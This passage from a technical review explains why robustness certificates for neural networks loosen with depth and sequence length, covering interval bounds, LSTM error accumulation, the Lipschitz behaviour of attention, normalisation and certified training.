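The distance to the nearest word that changes the answer stayed almost the same in the deeper models, so they were not much easier to fool with real words. Most of the decline is therefore probably due to loose bounds. Some of it may reflect a real loss of robustness, because an embedding that belongs to no word could change the answer at a smaller distance.

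Products may not be the main reason the interval bounds collapse. A 256 × 256 weight matrix whose entries are 1/16 or −1/16, with random signs, leaves the length of a typical perturbation unchanged because the signs mostly cancel. Interval arithmetic ignores the signs, so it multiplies every half-width by 256/16 = 16. Two such matrices in a row give a factor of 256 and three give 4,096, which covers the whole range of observed factors without any products of variables. Trained weights do not follow this random pattern, so this is only a rough guide.

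Backward propagation benefits from the same cancellation. Shi and colleagues show that, in an ordinary feed-forward network, a forward pass multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by |W| in every layer, while a backward pass multiplies it by W and keeps the signs.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about products. Their tuned product planes made almost no difference with one layer but raised the certified radius by up to 3.6 times with six layers. The relaxation of products must therefore cause a good part of the loss in those deeper models. Some loss would remain even with the best planes, because relaxing one operation at a time adds up maxima that cannot all occur together, as Ataei proved.

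Error still accumulates when the products are kept exact. The polynomial zonotopes of Zhang and colleagues need relaxations for softmax, layer normalisation and the activation function. In GPT-2, layer normalisation comes directly before the queries and keys, so its error also enters their product. BERT-tiny normalises after each block instead, so in that model the multiplication adds no error.

### The cell value of an LSTM

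An LSTM reuses its cell value at every time step:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Let f, c, i and g stand for the centres of the four ranges on the right, and r with the matching index for their half-widths. Applying the error rule to both products gives

new r_c ≤ (f + r_f) · r_c + |c| · r_f + (i · r_g + |g| · r_i + r_i r_g)

The factor f + r_f is the upper end of the forget gate's range, and it never exceeds 1. If it is 0.9 at every step, 35% of an old error is left after ten steps.

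Each step also adds new errors. If these total 0.05 per step and the gate's upper bound is 0.9, the half-width settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If the upper bound is 1, earlier errors don't shrink, so the half-width grows by 0.05 at every step.

Uncertainty in the forget gate adds error even when the old cell value is known exactly. If the old value is 5 and the gate lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the product ranges from 3.5 to 4.5, an error of up to 0.5 on either side of 4. For the same gate range, a larger stored value produces a larger error.

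Nor does it damp the errors that return to the gates through the hidden state. To see how strong this loop can be, suppose that all gates are at 0.5 and that both the cell value and the candidate are at 0.5, which the update leaves unchanged. Let K be the sum of the absolute recurrent weights into each gate and candidate, and let r_h be the half-width of the hidden values. For small errors, using the slopes of the sigmoid and tanh at these points, interval arithmetic gives

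new r_c ≈ 0.5 r_c + 0.63 K r_h

new r_h ≈ 0.20 r_c + 0.36 K r_h

These errors fade only if K is below about 1.65. With 32 units and weights of size 0.125, K is 4, and the errors soon grow by a factor of about 1.8 per step, even though the forget gate halves the cell's old error each time. Over seven steps, they grow by a factor of about 66.

If the 32 weights have random signs, changes in the hidden values partly cancel, and their typical effect is as if K were √32 · 0.125 ≈ 0.71. Real perturbations would then usually fade, even though the interval bounds grow rapidly. Linear bounds capture part of this cancellation, but they still become looser as sequences get longer, as POPQORN's results on LSTMs showed.

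In their June 2026 study, Lin and Hong split the ranges that enter the gates. They also tested plain recurrent networks, which have no products, on CIFAR-10 images turned into sequences of different lengths. They used the same procedure as in their LSTM tests, splitting the earliest of the selected neurons first because a tighter range there tightens the ranges at all later steps. The table shows how many of 50 failures they recovered by splitting in tanh networks.

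| Time steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| 12 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

The overall success rate falls from 62% at 8 steps to 20% at 32, so errors accumulate over time even when the network doesn't multiply variables. In the LSTM tests, the rate was already 21% at 7 steps. The extra relaxations in each LSTM step may explain this, but the LSTM tests also used a different dataset and smaller networks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gates.

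### Attention has no built-in limit

A function has Lipschitz bound K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. Such a bound can also certify a prediction. If the margin is 1 and has Lipschitz bound K, no input change smaller than 1/K can alter the predicted class.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product attention has no such bound over all inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all weights are 1, so that the score of tokens i and j is xᵢxⱼ. If xᵢ = 0, all its scores are zero, and its output is the plain average of the tokens. Moving xᵢ slightly away from zero shifts attention toward one end of the range, at a rate of

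variance of the tokens + 1/N

for N tokens. With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate is about 67. With 0, 100 and −100, it is about 6,667. The second token multiplies the effect of the first, and nothing in the formula limits how large it can be. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not help.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes the rate finite, but the bound on the rate then depends on the range of inputs allowed. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews bounds for attention that grow with input size and sequence length. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive local bounds that do not depend on sequence length, so the growth with length came from the earlier proofs rather than from attention itself.

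Kim and colleagues propose using the negative squared distance between query and key as the score, and producing both with the same matrix. Distant tokens then receive almost no attention. In the example with 0, 10 and −10, the first token attends almost entirely to itself, and the rate drops from 67 to about 1. In general, their bound on the largest change in any coordinate grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the sequence length.

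### Normalising queries and keys

Another option is to scale every query and key to length 1 before multiplying them. The change in a score then obeys

|q·k − q′·k′| ≤ ‖q − q′‖ + ‖k − k′‖

because each difference meets a vector of length 1. Large keys can no longer amplify an error in the query. The score also always lies between −1 and 1 (times a constant scale), so a verifier can cut its range back to these limits whatever errors arrive from earlier layers.

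The normalisation may reintroduce the problem. Dividing a vector by its length magnifies small changes by the reciprocal of that length, which grows without limit as the length approaches zero. Implementations usually add a small constant ε under the square root, which limits the factor to 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, sets ε to zero in this step and may therefore have no bound.

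The division also needs its own relaxation. In layer normalisation, this relaxation removed almost all of the certified radius even in one-layer models, and Shi and colleagues found in two-layer tests that the loss grows with depth. The table gives the certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer.

| Dataset | Layers | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
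| Yelp | 1 | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST | 1 | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.017% | 50% |

With two layers, the simplified models were 91.5% accurate on Yelp and 83.5% on SST, compared with 92.0% and 82.5% for the standard models. Removing layer normalisation entirely gave nearly the same certified shares as removing only the division, so the division causes almost all of the loss. Normalising queries and keys could therefore make a network less sensitive and still loosen the bounds a verifier computes for it.

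Dropping the division is harder in large models because they rely on normalisation to train stably. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each sub-layer can amplify a gradient at the start of training. The estimated factor is 1 plus a term that grows with the sub-layer's weights and shrinks as the values on the shortcut around it become more spread out. Keeping the weights small and the shortcut values widely spread prevented sudden jumps in the training loss. The same factor limits how much a small change in the input can grow, but the paper does not study verification.

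### Training for tight bounds

Certified training changes the weights to tighten the verifier's bounds. The training loss uses a lower bound on the margin over a small input box, often computed by interval bound propagation, instead of the ordinary margin. This loss penalises large entries in |W| and large centres in products, since both widen the bounds. In the LSTM example, reducing K from 4 to 1.5 would make the interval errors fade. Shi and colleagues cite two 2019 papers that trained convolutional networks and LSTMs this way.

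Newhouse and colleagues limit the weights directly. After every training step, they limit how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. They also change the shortcut around each block. An ordinary shortcut computes x + block(x), so a block that merely copies its input doubles it, and 24 such blocks would multiply a change by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. They use a weighted average instead,

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

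where N is the number of layers. If no block amplifies changes, the average does not either. They divide attention scores by d rather than √d, which keeps attention from amplifying changes when the input vectors have a root-mean-square size of 1.

Newhouse and colleagues found that a small image classifier without attention could have a much lower Lipschitz bound without losing accuracy. Two networks both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound also withstood adversarial attacks better, but the paper does not report certified radii.

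The results for transformers with 145 million parameters are less encouraging. These models predict the next token of internet text, and only the baseline uses layer normalisation.

| Largest stretch allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

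The last model matched the baseline's accuracy with four times as much training text, but its Lipschitz bound is too large to certify a useful radius. With a margin of 1, the certified radius would be 10⁻²⁶⁴. Once the matrices can stretch vectors, the activations may exceed size 1, the guarantee for attention weakens, and the bound multiplies from layer to layer.

Much of that number probably comes from looseness in the bound. The largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far below what the worst case would allow. Newhouse and colleagues multiply together the separate worst cases for every component, and they suggest tighter ways of combining the components as future work. On a much easier task, predicting the next character of Shakespeare's plays, a three-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2.
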